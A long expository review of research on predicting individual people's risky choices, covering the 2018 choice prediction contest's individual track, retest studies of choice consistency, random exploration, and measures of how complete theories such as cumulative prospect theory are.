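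Before the contest opened, the organisers had also struggled to find a second baseline that would clearly beat the average. They tried many statistical techniques and ideas from psychology, such as BEAST, and the factorization machine was the best they could find.

### How the factorization machine used personal data

*Factorization Machines* (Rendle, 2010) introduced this method for data in which most combinations never occur. The standard example is film ratings. Most viewers have seen only a small fraction of films, but a service can still guess that someone will like a film if people with similar tastes liked it. In the contest, the targets corresponded to viewers and the hidden problems to unseen films.

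The organisers gave the factorization machine only two facts about each observation, namely who was choosing and which block of which problem it was. With these inputs, the forecast is

w₀ + w(person) + w(block) + v(person) · v(block).

The first three terms are an overall average, a correction for the person and a correction for the block. The last term captures how well the person and the problem match. Each v is a short list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. During training, the algorithm adjusts all these numbers until the forecasts fit the observed choice rates.

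Suppose each list contains one number. A problem's number might be high when the problem involves a large possible loss, and a person's number might be low when that person avoids such losses. The algorithm is not given these meanings. If the problem's number is 0.4 and the person's is −0.3, their product lowers the forecast by 12 percentage points. The algorithm estimates the person's number from the 25 problems they answered and the problem's number from the people who answered it, so it can forecast a person's choice in a problem they did not answer.

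Plonsky and colleagues first converted each choice rate to a maximisation rate, the share of choices that went to the option with the higher expected value, and converted the forecasts back afterwards. This makes the personal correction easier to interpret, because some people may follow expected value more closely than others in all kinds of problems, whereas a general preference for whichever option is labelled B would be harder to explain.

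The factorization machine's error was 0.231 higher than the average baseline's on the table's scale. Moving every baseline forecast up or down by five percentage points at random would cost about as much. Three features of the set-up could have contributed:

- The algorithm had to estimate the average for each block as one part of a larger sum. The baseline took it directly from the data.
- It had to fit several numbers to each person from 25 problems. Each target had 125 observed block rates, but rates from the same problem probably move together, and the algorithm made no direct use of that.
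- It had no information about payoffs or probabilities. It could discover that two problems were similar only from the way people chose in them.

It is also possible that a target's choices in 25 problems contain very little information about their choices in the other five, in which case improving the algorithm would not help.

### The switching rule and the logistic regression

The runner-up compared each target's choices in the 25 known problems with the average baseline and with the forecasts of a BEAST variant that had come eighth in the aggregate track. It then used whichever was closer to those choices to predict the target's behaviour in the hidden problems.

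This rule uses personal data only to choose between two descriptions of a typical person, because the BEAST variant produces the same forecast for everyone. It therefore cannot represent what is unusual about the target. It helps only if the people it switches to the BEAST variant differ from the average in the same direction as that variant does.

The two forecasts are also so close together that chance can easily decide which one fits a person better. In the aggregate track, the BEAST variant typically missed the observed average by about 0.08, while a target typically departs from the average by about 0.31. Let g be the gap between the two forecasts and d the person's departure from the average. The BEAST variant's squared error then exceeds the baseline's by

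(d − g)² − d² = g² − 2gd.

The first term averages 0.08² = 0.0064. For a person with no real resemblance to BEAST, the second term averages zero, but its typical size is 2 × 0.08 × 0.31 = 0.05, eight times as large. Over 25 problems, the expected total is 25 × 0.0064 = 0.16 and its standard deviation is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. About a quarter of such people would therefore look more like BEAST than like the average by chance. If the five blocks of each problem were independent evidence, the share would fall to about 7%.

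Switching those people replaces a good forecast with a slightly worse one. The rule's loss was only 0.016 on the table's scale, so it either switched few people or improved the forecasts for some of them. Plonsky and colleagues do not report how many people it switched.

The logistic regression in third place used a more direct measure of the person, the target's maximisation rate in the 25 known problems. Its other inputs were the average baseline's forecast, which option had the higher expected value, the size of the difference in expected value and several interactions. The forecast for a person who usually maximises would be closer to the higher-value option than the forecast for the average person.

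This is a reasonable idea, and the regression's failure is not clear evidence against it. A logistic regression passes its weighted total through an S-shaped curve. If the baseline's forecast enters that total as an ordinary input, the curve distorts it, so the regression cannot simply reproduce the baseline and add a personal correction. Some of the extra error may come from this distortion.

None of the entries that Plonsky and colleagues describe simply took the average baseline and added a cautious correction for the person's general tendency. The shrinkage formula in the first section gives the best size for such a correction and the improvement one could have expected from it.

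### How much improvement the contest could detect

The published resamples allow a rough estimate of how much luck was involved. The logistic regression had an error 0.30 higher than the winner's on the table's scale, but beat the winner in 21% of resamples. If the gap between their errors follows a bell curve across resamples, its standard deviation is about 0.4. The same calculation for the fourth- and fifth-place entries gives between 0.4 and 0.5. An entry that departed from the baseline about as much as these did could therefore gain or lose 0.4 just because of which people and problems were in the test.

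Now suppose, as in the first section's example, that people differ in one general tendency, such as how often they choose the option with the higher expected value, and that nothing else about them carries over between problems. The variance of a target's choice rate around the average is about 0.093, after subtracting a small amount for the baseline's own sampling error. If c is the part of this variance due to the general tendency and the forecaster has observed 25 other problems, the best fraction is

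w = c / (c + (0.093 − c)/25),

and using it lowers the MSE by w × c. The calculation treats the 25 choices in each problem as a single observation of the person.

| Standard deviation of the general tendency | Best fraction w | Reduction in MSE (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 7 percentage points | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 15 percentage points | 0.89 | 2.00 |

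A tendency with a standard deviation of 15 points would have let a competent entry cut the error from 9.4 to about 7.4, and 12 teams and the organisers would probably not all have missed it. A standard deviation of ten points would probably have been detectable too. At five or seven points, the gain would be smaller than the luck of drawing 30 people, so a model that was really better could have finished behind the baseline.

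The contest is therefore fairly good evidence against large differences between people in a simple tendency that carries over between these problems, and weak evidence against moderate ones. All 12 entries predicted the choices of the same 30 people, so the number of entries adds less evidence than it might seem to. If those people happened to be unusually close to average in their general habits, every entry that used personal data would have been at a disadvantage.

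The contest also cannot rule out personal tendencies that the entrants did not think to model, or that take more than 25 problems to measure. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) used other data in *Cross-Centaur* and report that a language model trained on 591 people's choices in 12 tasks picked up personal tendencies that carry over between tasks.

### Why the average was so hard to beat

The sampling error in an average of 90 people adds only about 0.093/90 = 0.001 to the MSE, around 1% of the total. So an entrant could improve substantially on the baseline only by predicting how the target differed from the average.

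Models of average choice could add little to the baseline in the individual track. The winner of the aggregate track had an ENO of 23.7, while the individual baseline drew on at least 90 people. The best blend would give the model a weight of about 24/(24 + 90), or 21%, and lower the MSE by only about 0.02 on the table's scale. An entrant who added BEAST to the baseline with a slightly wrong weight could easily lose more than this gain.

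A forecaster who faces a new problem has no such average to copy and needs a model. If the aggregate winner had been as accurate on the hidden problems as it was in its own track, its error for these targets would have been about 9.8, only 0.4 higher than the baseline's, even though the baseline used the actual choices of at least 90 people in each problem. The individual track therefore shows that entrants added little to a known average by studying each person. It is not evidence that BEAST or other models of the average are poor.

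### Noise or reactions to particular problems

Independent noise alone cannot explain the baseline's error of 0.093. Suppose people did not differ, so that everyone chose B with the same probability p in a given block, and that they made each of the five choices independently. The variance of a person's choice rate would then be p(1 − p)/5, which is at most 0.25/5 = 0.05. The observed value is almost twice that.

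The same reasoning gives a minimum for heterogeneity. Let N be the noise in a single choice and H the heterogeneity in the block. For five independent choices, N/5 + H = 0.093. The total variance of a single choice, N + H, cannot exceed 0.25. Together these imply

H ≥ (0.093 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.054.

On these assumptions, at least 58% of the baseline's error would come from differences between people in the given problem. A forecaster who knew each target's probability in each block could reduce the error from 9.4 to 3.9 or less.

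But the assumption of independence is doubtful, since participants in the 2015 contest usually repeated their previous choice. Choices can also depend on earlier ones in simpler tasks. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (2013), 12 people repeatedly chose between two options, and a rule that predicted each choice from the previous one was right 64% of the time in one experiment and 62% in another.

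A participant who is indifferent between A and B might pick B on a whim and stick with it for the whole block because there is no reason to change. Their choice rate for B would be 1, far from an average of 0.5, even though they have no lasting preference for B and might have stuck with A on another day. If a person's choices within a block had a correlation of about 0.2, this kind of noise could account for all of the observed error in problems where the population splits evenly. The correlation would have to be higher in problems with a clear majority.

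The baseline could have won for two different reasons. People may settle on an option more or less by chance and stay with it for a while, or they may have stable reactions that are specific to each problem. In both cases, a target's choices in 25 other problems would not help predict the five hidden ones, and the average would be the best available forecast.

The explanations differ in how much other data would help a forecaster. If people's reactions to particular problems are stable, observing the target once in a hidden problem would greatly improve the forecast for that problem, even weeks later. If people settle on an option by chance, their choices in the first block might help to predict the second block, but not a new session. The organisers hid all five blocks of each hidden problem, so entrants could not use a target's early choices to forecast later ones.

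### Later work on the same data

Rajan and Miyapuram (2020), in *PsychFM*, tried to predict individuals by combining a factorization machine with psychological theory. The factorization machine received the identities of the person and the problem. A ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights to reduce the fitting of chance patterns, received 28 features of the problem, 13 of which came from the ideas behind BEAST. The final forecast weighted the factorization machine by 0.529 and the ridge regression by 0.463.

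On the contest table's scale, the factorization machine alone had an MSE of 7.63, the ridge regression 7.80 and the combination 6.8. These are well below the contest's 9.4, but the task was easier because Rajan and Miyapuram predicted each person's average over all 25 choices in a problem, which is less noisy than the average over a block of five. They also made their own random split, hiding five problems per person, and did not test the average baseline.

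That baseline might have done as well as their best model. The calculation again assumes that choices are independent and that each person's probability stays the same throughout a problem. If the total variance of a single choice is 0.25, the earlier equations give an H of 0.054 and an N of 0.196, and averaging 25 choices leaves an error of 0.054 + 0.196/25 = 0.062. If the total variance is 0.20, the error is 0.072. The average baseline would score between 6.2 and 7.2 without using any information about the person. If people change their minds between blocks, the baseline's error would be even lower.

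It is also unclear from the separate results how much the personal data contributed. The ridge regression on problem features used no information about the person, yet it performed nearly as well as the factorization machine. When Rajan and Miyapuram gave a ridge regression only the identities of the person and the problem, its error rose to 8.36. That model roughly predicts the average for the problem plus a correction for the person, so if the correction were useful, the model would probably do better than one without personal data. The combination may have improved on its parts mainly because it described the problems better.

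In 2019, Plonsky and colleagues promised a fuller account of the individual track in a future paper, which does not seem to have appeared. The abstract of Plonsky and colleagues' 2025 article does not mention the track.

The hidden choices are now public in *All raw data for CPC18*, which contains all 694,500 choices from both tracks, including those of the 30 targets. Researchers could use it to test a shrunken personal correction on all 240 participants in the 2017 experiment instead of 30, which would considerably reduce the role of luck. They could also give a model the first block of a problem and measure how much that improves its forecasts for the next four blocks. The data cannot show whether people would choose the same way on another day, because each participant attended only one session of about 45 minutes.

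## How consistently people repeat their own choices

To find out whether people would choose the same way on another day, researchers have to retest them on the same questions after a delay.

In *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, Sifar and Srivastava (2022) tested how consistently people on the campus of IIT Kanpur in India repeated their choices, using the 60 problems from the first experiment of the 2010 contest. Each participant answered 30 problems in the first week, then saw half of them again one week later and the other half two weeks later, mixed in with new ones. In the description condition, 58 people read the payoffs and probabilities and chose without pay. In the experience condition, 47 others sampled outcomes from two buttons before choosing, for a small payment.

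One of the problems was the gamble on 24.3 shekels described in the first section. 65% of the Technion students had taken that gamble, while in Kanpur 43% took it the first time and 50% the second.

A shift of seven points in a group can hide many people who changed their minds in opposite directions. To measure agreement within individuals, Sifar and Srivastava used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

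κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of repeated problems to which a person gave the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if the two answers were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.32 for decisions from description. For someone who gambles half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.32 means giving the same answer 66% of the time. For someone who gambles 30% of the time, chance agreement is 58%, so the same kappa means giving the same answer 71% of the time. So people reversed roughly 29% to 34% of their choices.

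The table compares these retests with models of average choice.

| Condition | Forecast | Correlation | MSE | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The same people's second answers | 0.85 | 0.0116 | 0.32 |
| Description | 2010 winning regression, fitted to the other Kanpur session | 0.84–0.87 | 0.011 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Description | 2010 winning regression, on the contest's test data | 0.94 | 0.0126 | – |
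| Description with feedback | BEAST, on the 2015 data | 0.95 | 0.0098 | – |
| Experience | The same people's second answers | 0.89 | 0.0137 | 0.33 |
| Experience | Small-samples model, fitted to the other Kanpur session | 0.84–0.86 | 0.025–0.030 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Experience | Small-samples model, on the contest's test data | 0.80 | 0.0244 | 0.19 |

### Can a forecast be too precise?

In decisions from description, the contest models matched group choice rates better than people's second answers matched their first. Sifar and Srivastava concluded that the models are over-precise. In their view, if people reproduce their own choice rates with a correlation of only 0.85, a model that reaches 0.95 must be fitting chance variation in one session. They proposed the retest correlation as a benchmark, beyond which a better fit is no longer evidence for a model. They saw no such problem in decisions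 from experience, because the models did not exceed the benchmark.

The regression that won the 2010 contest had a correlation of 0.93 and an MSE of 0.004 when fitted to everyone's first answers and scored on the same answers. When it was fitted to one session and tested on the other, the correlation fell to about 0.85 and the MSE rose to 0.011. Of 16 well-known models fitted to the Technion data and tested on the Kanpur data, none clearly beat the benchmark, and even expected value did almost as well.

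The trouble with the benchmark is that the second session is a noisy measurement too. Suppose each observed choice rate is T plus an error, where T is the rate that the participants' underlying tendencies imply. If the errors are independent and equally large in both sessions, the correlation between the sessions is

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error)).

A model that knew T exactly would have no error of its own. Its correlation with either session would be the square root of r, and the square root of 0.85 is 0.92. A perfect model should therefore beat the retest. (A model that knew the rates for the whole population, but not which people had taken part, would reach about 0.9.)

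The benchmark also depends on how many people answered each problem, which was about 29 per session. In an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, Sifar and Srivastava reported correlations of 0.78 after one week and 0.67 after two, with about half as many people per problem. Doubling the number of people halves the error variance, which turns a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r). That gives 0.88 and 0.80, or 0.84 on average, close to the 0.85 they found after pooling the two delays. With 290 people per problem, the correlation would be about 0.98, even if each person's choices were no more consistent.

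The size of the shifts fits this explanation. If a third of 29 people change their answer, and changes in either direction are equally likely, the expected squared difference between the two choice rates is 0.333/29 = 0.0115, close to the observed 0.0116. The two largest shifts were 25 percentage points each, and chance alone should produce one or two shifts of that size among 60 problems. The data therefore show no sign that the group's underlying rates changed.

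The regression's apparent decline between sessions is also partly due to sample size. The MSE of 0.004 is based on choice rates from all 58 people, but the MSE of 0.011 is based on rates from only 29. Sampling error alone is about 0.004 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, which accounts for roughly half of the rise in MSE. The rest could be because models usually predict less accurately on data they were not fitted to.

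Sifar and Srivastava also calculated that if two sessions correlate 0.85 and a model correlates 0.98 with one of them, its correlation with the other cannot exceed 0.94. The calculation is correct but rules out little, because a forecast can still correlate up to 0.96 with both sessions at once. A perfect model's correlation of 0.92 is well within that limit.

Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the 2010 results, because a model that had fitted noise in the first experiment would have done worse on the held-out second one. BEAST's 0.95 came from problems with at least 80 people each and repeated choices, so its maximum possible value was higher than Kanpur's.

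Part of the warning still holds. With 29 people per problem, two good models can differ by less than the noise in the data, and a slightly better fit is then weak evidence about which is right. The Kanpur data also show that the regression transferred less well to a new population than to another day. When Sifar and Srivastava fitted it to the Technion students and tested it on all 58 Kanpur participants, its MSE was 0.023, twice its error between sessions.

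### The noise ceiling for one person

Averaging over more people removes noise from a group's choice rate, but not from one person's next choice. For Kanpur, choice noise is about 0.15 to 0.17, calculated as half the share of reversed answers, if a person's two answers to the same problem are independent. The published choice rates imply that a single choice within a problem has a total variance of about 0.22, which is also the MSE of the average baseline. Noise would then make up between two thirds and three quarters of the baseline's error, and even knowing each person's exact tendency in each problem could reduce that error only to about 0.15 to 0.17.

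One earlier answer to the same question is much less useful for prediction than such knowledge. Guessing that everyone would choose with the majority in each problem would have been right about 65% of the time, and guessing that people would repeat their earlier answer would have been right 66% to 71% of the time. As a probability forecast, treating a repeat as certain gives an MSE of 0.29 to 0.34, which is worse than the 0.22 from using the population average. Shrinking the earlier answer towards the average, as in the first section, reduces the error to about 0.20 or 0.21.

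Predictions of individual choices could in principle exceed a kappa of 0.32, for the same reason that predictions for groups could exceed 0.85. Suppose everyone has a favourite option in each problem and picks it 78% of the time, with half the people favouring each option. Two answers by the same person then agree with probability 0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66, which gives a kappa of about 0.32. A forecaster who knew everyone's favourites would be right 78% of the time, for a kappa of 0.56. The best group model in Kanpur reached only 0.14, so models that use information about the person have room to improve on it, though not nearly enough to make reliable yes-or-no predictions.

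These figures are rough. The conference paper reported a kappa of 0.25 for both delays with the same 58 participants, which would mean even more noise. The participants were unpaid and answered online, and some may have answered carelessly.

### How often people reverse their choices in other studies

Other retests have found more consistency. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) gave 155 people 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. In a second experiment, 28 people chose between 72 pairs of gambles 12 times over three days within a week. The researchers compared their results with those of two earlier experiments by John Hey (2001) and Glöckner and Pachur (2012).

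| Retest | Time between answers | Answers reversed | Implied choice noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | Successive rounds | 10% | 0.05 |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | Within one session | 19% | 0.10 |
| Glöckner and Pachur | One week | 21% | 0.11 |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | Up to a week | 24% | 0.12 |
| Sifar and Srivastava, description | One or two weeks | 29–34%, from kappa | 0.15–0.17 |

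How often people repeat their own choices varies widely, probably partly because of differences in the problems. The options in the 2010 problems were close in expected value, which made choosing between them difficult. People who answer twice in one sitting may also remember their first answers.

Spicer and colleagues tested some of these influences. In their first experiment, people were more consistent when the expected values of the two gambles were further apart. In the second, their two statistical methods gave conflicting results on this. In both experiments, consistency fell as more trials came between the two answers and rose with practice. Repeating the problems in the same order made no difference, so the preceding questions do not seem to change people's minds. Practice did not bring choices closer to maximizing expected value, and people seemed instead to settle on simpler habits,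 such as avoiding the worst outcome.

The fall in consistency over time suggests that people's tendencies drift. If so, recent choices should be better evidence about a person than old ones. Over longer periods, the drift may matter more for individuals than for groups. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) reports that when 86 people were retested after a month, the parameters of prospect theory were remarkably stable in the aggregate, but a third of the individuals showed significant instability. Glöckner and Pachur did find some persistence in individuals. They fitted CPT to each participant in two sessions a week apart, and all of its parameters were correlated over time.

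In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva studied why people change their answers. They asked participants to choose between lotteries and repeated some of the questions three times, far apart and without warning. 90% of participants changed their answer to at least one repeated question. Later in the session, participants answered questions three times in a row, knowing that each would come up three times, and 71% still varied their answers. Both figures are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with the shares of choices in the table.

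Reversals occurred almost exclusively on what the researchers call hard questions, where neither lottery is clearly better. For example, one lottery might offer a safer payment and the other a larger prize, giving a person good reasons to choose either. Hard questions were not always those with the closest expected values, and differences in expected utility between the lotteries poorly predicted which questions produced reversals. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, an overview of later work, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) again report essentially no variation on other types of question.

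Many people seem to vary their answers on purpose. Of those who changed their answer when the same question was repeated in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. Of all participants, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them. When the stakes were ten times as high, half the participants still varied their answers to one question repeated three times.

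People who changed their answers when the same question was repeated far apart also tended to change them when it was repeated in a row. A forecaster might therefore use past choices to identify people who tend to choose at random, even when those choices don't help predict the next answer. For these people, the best forecast on hard questions is a probability near 50%.

### Randomness and causes nobody has measured

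A reversed choice is not necessarily random. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of someone who avoids a favourite restaurant because a former partner has just walked in. A researcher who did not see the former partner would record the choice as noise.

In the experience condition in Kanpur, people who sampled a gamble twice usually saw different outcomes each time. When Sifar and Srivastava looked only at problems where both sets of samples favoured the same option by nearly the same amount, kappa rose from 0.33 to between 0.73 and 0.78. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from differences in what people had seen, which a forecaster with access to their samples could have taken into account.

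Wang and Wilson applied the same idea to exploration, where people have a reason to behave unpredictably. In their task, participants chose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The first four plays of each game were fixed, and participants then had either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile, and people's first free choice becomes more variable. Without telling participants, the researchers repeated each game several minutes later with the same fixed plays and the same payouts.

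If this extra variability came entirely from features of the game that Wang and Wilson's model left out, people would choose the same way both times. If it were independent noise, their two choices would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the machine with the lower observed average. The 65 participants switched at a rate between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimated that the omitted features accounted for 14% of the unexplained variability, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%. The other 86% is an upper limit on randomness, because it also includes the effects of anything that changed between the two games, such as where people were looking or what they remembered from earlier games.

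In *Random Exploration is Random* (November 2026), Luo, Xiong and colleagues, including Wilson, used more powerful models to look for hidden order in such choices. They combined data from 1,392 people who had played 169,376 games of this kind, trained several types of neural network to predict the first free choice, and compared them with the standard model, a three-parameter logistic regression. If the regression merely missed some complicated rule that people follow in long games, the networks should have learned it and predicted choices in long games nearly as well as in short ones.

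| Model | Correct, one free choice | Correct, six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Simple model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, not told who is choosing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks, told who is choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Without the person's identity, the networks predicted no better than the simple model. Including it added 2.8 percentage points in long games and 0.8 in short ones, although the researchers had about 120 games per person. Fitting the simple model separately to each person improved predictions slightly in long games and worsened them in short ones, perhaps because the separate estimates were noisier.

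The gap between short and long games narrowed to 6 points. It was present in people's first game, so it can't come only from strategies they develop with practice. It also remained when the networks could use information from earlier games. Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer plays remained, as expected if people vary their choices to explore.

Luo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that random exploration "truly is substantially random". Their discussion is rightly more cautious. The results make it unlikely that choices only seem random because the simple model has the wrong form, but a network can only find causes that are reflected in its inputs. These networks' inputs were the payouts, the choices, the type of game and the person's identity, with no measures of gaze, fidgeting, attention or boredom, any of which might determine a choice.

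The distinction between true randomness and a passing mood makes no practical difference to someone who forecasts from a description of the problem and a record of past choices, since neither is in the record. It would matter to a forecaster who could also measure people as they decide. Luo and colleagues propose recording eye movements, body movements, pupil size and heart rate, which could make some of these choices predictable, but only when the recording takes place during the decision.

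## The value people put on lotteries: one model for all, or a few types of people

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Economists can get a more precise answer by measuring a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds as good as a lottery. Someone might value an even chance of 20 francs or nothing at 8 francs, although its expected value is 10. Experimenters show the person a list of sure amounts and let them choose between each amount and the lottery. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the person switches.

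Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper published a dataset of this kind in 2010, and several later papers reuse it. In it, 179 students in Zurich valued the same 50 lotteries, half with gains and half with losses. Each lottery had two possible outcomes with known probabilities. Nearly every student answered every question, which gave 8,906 certainty equivalents.

### How complete is a theory?

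Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, tested how well expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory (CPT) predict these answers. Their benchmark was the forecast that everyone values a lottery at its expected value. They randomly split the answers into ten parts and predicted each part with models fitted to the other nine.

| Forecast | MSE | Completeness |
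|---|---|---|
| Expected value (benchmark) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| CPT | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

CPT's advantage comes almost entirely from its decision weights, because the fitted value curves are nearly straight. The weights follow

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525. A 5% chance gets a weight of about 10%, and a 95% chance only about 70%. Expected utility has no such weights, and with an almost straight utility curve it makes nearly the same forecasts as expected value.

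An error of 67.38 is hard to interpret on its own. The students valued the same lottery differently, so a model that predicts one number per lottery cannot match them all. Predicting the average answer gives the lowest squared error. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts each lottery's average answer in the training data. This is the average baseline from the earlier sections, applied to valuations instead of choices.

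Completeness is the share of the gap between the benchmark and this limit that a model closes. BEAST-GB's 96% is a completeness score. For CPT, completeness is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43/38.23, or 95%.

The lookup table estimates the limit well only if its averages are precise. Each row averages about 160 training answers, so by the first section's formula for the error of an average, sampling error accounts for only about 0.4 of the table's error of 65.58. The same formula predicts an error of 69.2 for a table with a tenth of the data, and Fudenberg and colleagues measured 69.47. CPT's equivalent number of observations is about 30 here, and expected utility's is about 2. These figures aren't comparable with those from the contests, because models there had to predict new problems.

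A low error does not imply high completeness either. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to make up random sequences of eight coin flips, and predicted the last flip from the first seven. Always forecasting a 50% chance of heads gives an MSE of 0.25. The better of two psychological theories lowered the MSE to 0.2492, while a lookup table lowered it to 0.2441. The theory was therefore only 14% complete.

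The score also depends on which problems the experimenter chose. A model of people's first moves in simple games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, in which one move was much better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random. CPT's 95% was likewise measured on these 50 lotteries, none of which had more than two outcomes.

### Differences that completeness leaves out

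CPT removed 35% of the benchmark's error, and the lookup table removed 37%. The remaining 63% of the error comes from lasting differences between students and noise in their answers. As with BEAST-GB, this remaining error does not lower a theory's completeness score, and a theory that scored 100% would still give every student the same forecast.

The lowest achievable error depends on which inputs the forecaster has. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the paper, defines completeness as the fraction of predictable variation that a model captures. The predictable variation changes when the forecaster learns something about the person. With only prizes and probabilities as inputs, CPT captures almost all of the predictable variation for these lotteries, so a better forecast needs other inputs.

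### Three groups from five answers

In an extension of the 2019 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues used each student's answers to other lotteries as an additional input. They used five of the 50 lotteries to sort the students and the other 45 for the test. They trained their method on 100 students and tested it on 71 others.

They sorted the students with k-means, an algorithm that treats each student's five valuations as a point in five-dimensional space. It starts with three centres, assigns each student to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. A new student joins the group with the nearest centre. The lookup table then predicts that student's answer to each of the 45 test lotteries using the average answer of the training students in the same group.

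With three groups, the lookup table's error was 55.45, compared with 65.58 for a single average, a reduction of 15.4% if the two test sets were equally difficult. The expected-value benchmark has no groups or fitted parameters, so its error can be used to compare the difficulty of the test sets. That error was 103.81 for the full data, but for the smaller test set the paper gives 91.13 in one table and 104.17 in the next.

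If 104.17 is correct, the sets were about equally hard and the gain is real. If 91.13 is correct, the smaller set was easier. A single average would then have had an error of roughly 57.6 on the smaller set, and the three groups would have reduced that error by only about 4%. The published completeness scores match 104.17, but they appear in the same table, so they can't confirm which number is right. The two lookup errors also have standard errors of 3.0 and 6.3, so a difference of 10 could be partly due to chance.

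*How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, a 2020 draft by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, offers a rough second check. Using only the 25 lotteries with gains, it calculates the best achievable error in each of three groups that Bruhin and colleagues had identified in their own data.

| Group | Share of answers | Expected-value error | Best achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 39.90 | 29.59 |
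| 2 | 26% | 150.10 | 36.30 |
| 3 | 59% | 99.94 | 67.05 |

The groups' best achievable errors, weighted by group size, average 53.5, which is 14% below the 61.87 for a single average over everyone. This agrees with the larger estimate of the gain, but this check also has problems. The groups' expected-value errors average 103.7, but the same forecasts had an error of 98.3 for the whole sample. Bruhin and colleagues also formed the groups from answers to the same set of lotteries, which makes the groups look more useful than they would be for predicting new answers. A gain of around 15% is plausible but not well established.

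The groups differ in how predictable their members are. Students in group 1 valued lotteries at fairly close to their expected value. Group 2's valuations were furthest from expected value, but its members deviated in similar ways, so the group's average predicts them well. Group 3 contains most of the students, and its average predicts its members less accurately than the overall average predicts a typical student. Its members may differ more from one another or answer less consistently. The students valued each lottery only once, so these two explanations can't be separated.

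Sorting people into groups barely changes CPT's completeness. In the draft, CPT was 91% complete on average with separate parameters for each group, compared with 95% with one set of parameters for everyone. Grouping made CPT's forecasts more accurate, but it also improved the lookup table that defines 100%, so completeness alone doesn't show that grouping helped.

Five answers improved predictions here, although nobody in the 2018 contest beat the average by using a target's choices in 25 other problems. One likely reason is that a certainty equivalent contains more information than a single choice, since it summarises a list of choices between a lottery and sure amounts. The Zurich lotteries were also much more alike than the contest problems, some of which hid the probabilities, and most choices in the contest followed feedback. Some of the consistency might come from the way people fill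 in lists. A student who always switches near the middle of the list would be easier to predict, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Types of people within a theory

A forecaster can't look up past valuations for a lottery that nobody has valued yet, so they need a theory, and researchers can let its parameters differ between types of people. Fudenberg and Puri did this in *Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk* (2021) for 201 people recruited online. Each person valued 30 lotteries with two, four or six possible outcomes and prizes between $1 and $10. The paper's 2023 revision uses new data.

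The best of their models combines CPT with a dislike of complexity. It takes a lottery's CPT value and subtracts a penalty that rises with the number of outcomes. Each person belongs to one of up to three groups, and each group has its own value curve, decision weights and complexity penalty. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each group, given the current parameters, and re-estimating the parameters given those probabilities.

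Fudenberg and Puri tested the models on the same people's valuations of lotteries left out of the fitting. Expected value had a mean squared error (MSE) of 4.284, and the three-group model had 2.477. They used k-means as the limit for comparison, and its MSE was 2.337. The three-group model achieved 93% of k-means' improvement over expected value. K-means also had an advantage, because it averaged other group members' answers to the lottery it was predicting, while the three-group model was fitted without any answers to that lottery.

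Fudenberg and Puri used a separate set of held-out lotteries to choose how many groups to divide people into. The errors on that set show how much the grouping improved the predictions.

| Model | One group | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3.281 | 3.095 | 3.146 |
| CPT | 3.048 | 2.520 | 2.511 |
| CPT with complexity cost | 3.068 | 2.507 | 2.472 |

Splitting people into three groups reduced the combined model's error by 19%, with almost all of the improvement coming from the second group. Adding the complexity cost to CPT made little difference by comparison on these lotteries, whatever the number of groups. Grouping improved expected utility's forecasts much less, which suggests that people differ mainly in ways its single curve cannot represent.

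The two larger groups, together about four fifths of the sample, distort probabilities mildly, while the third distorts them strongly. Fudenberg and Puri used the fitted groups to predict the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that no single utility curve can explain. Their model predicts this pattern in 0.2% of cases in the first group, 12% in the second and 62% in the third. The average prediction is 18%, somewhat above the 6%, 8% and 15% found in three earlier experiments with real money. Those experiments can test only the average, and nobody checked whether the people in the third group are the ones who show the paradox.

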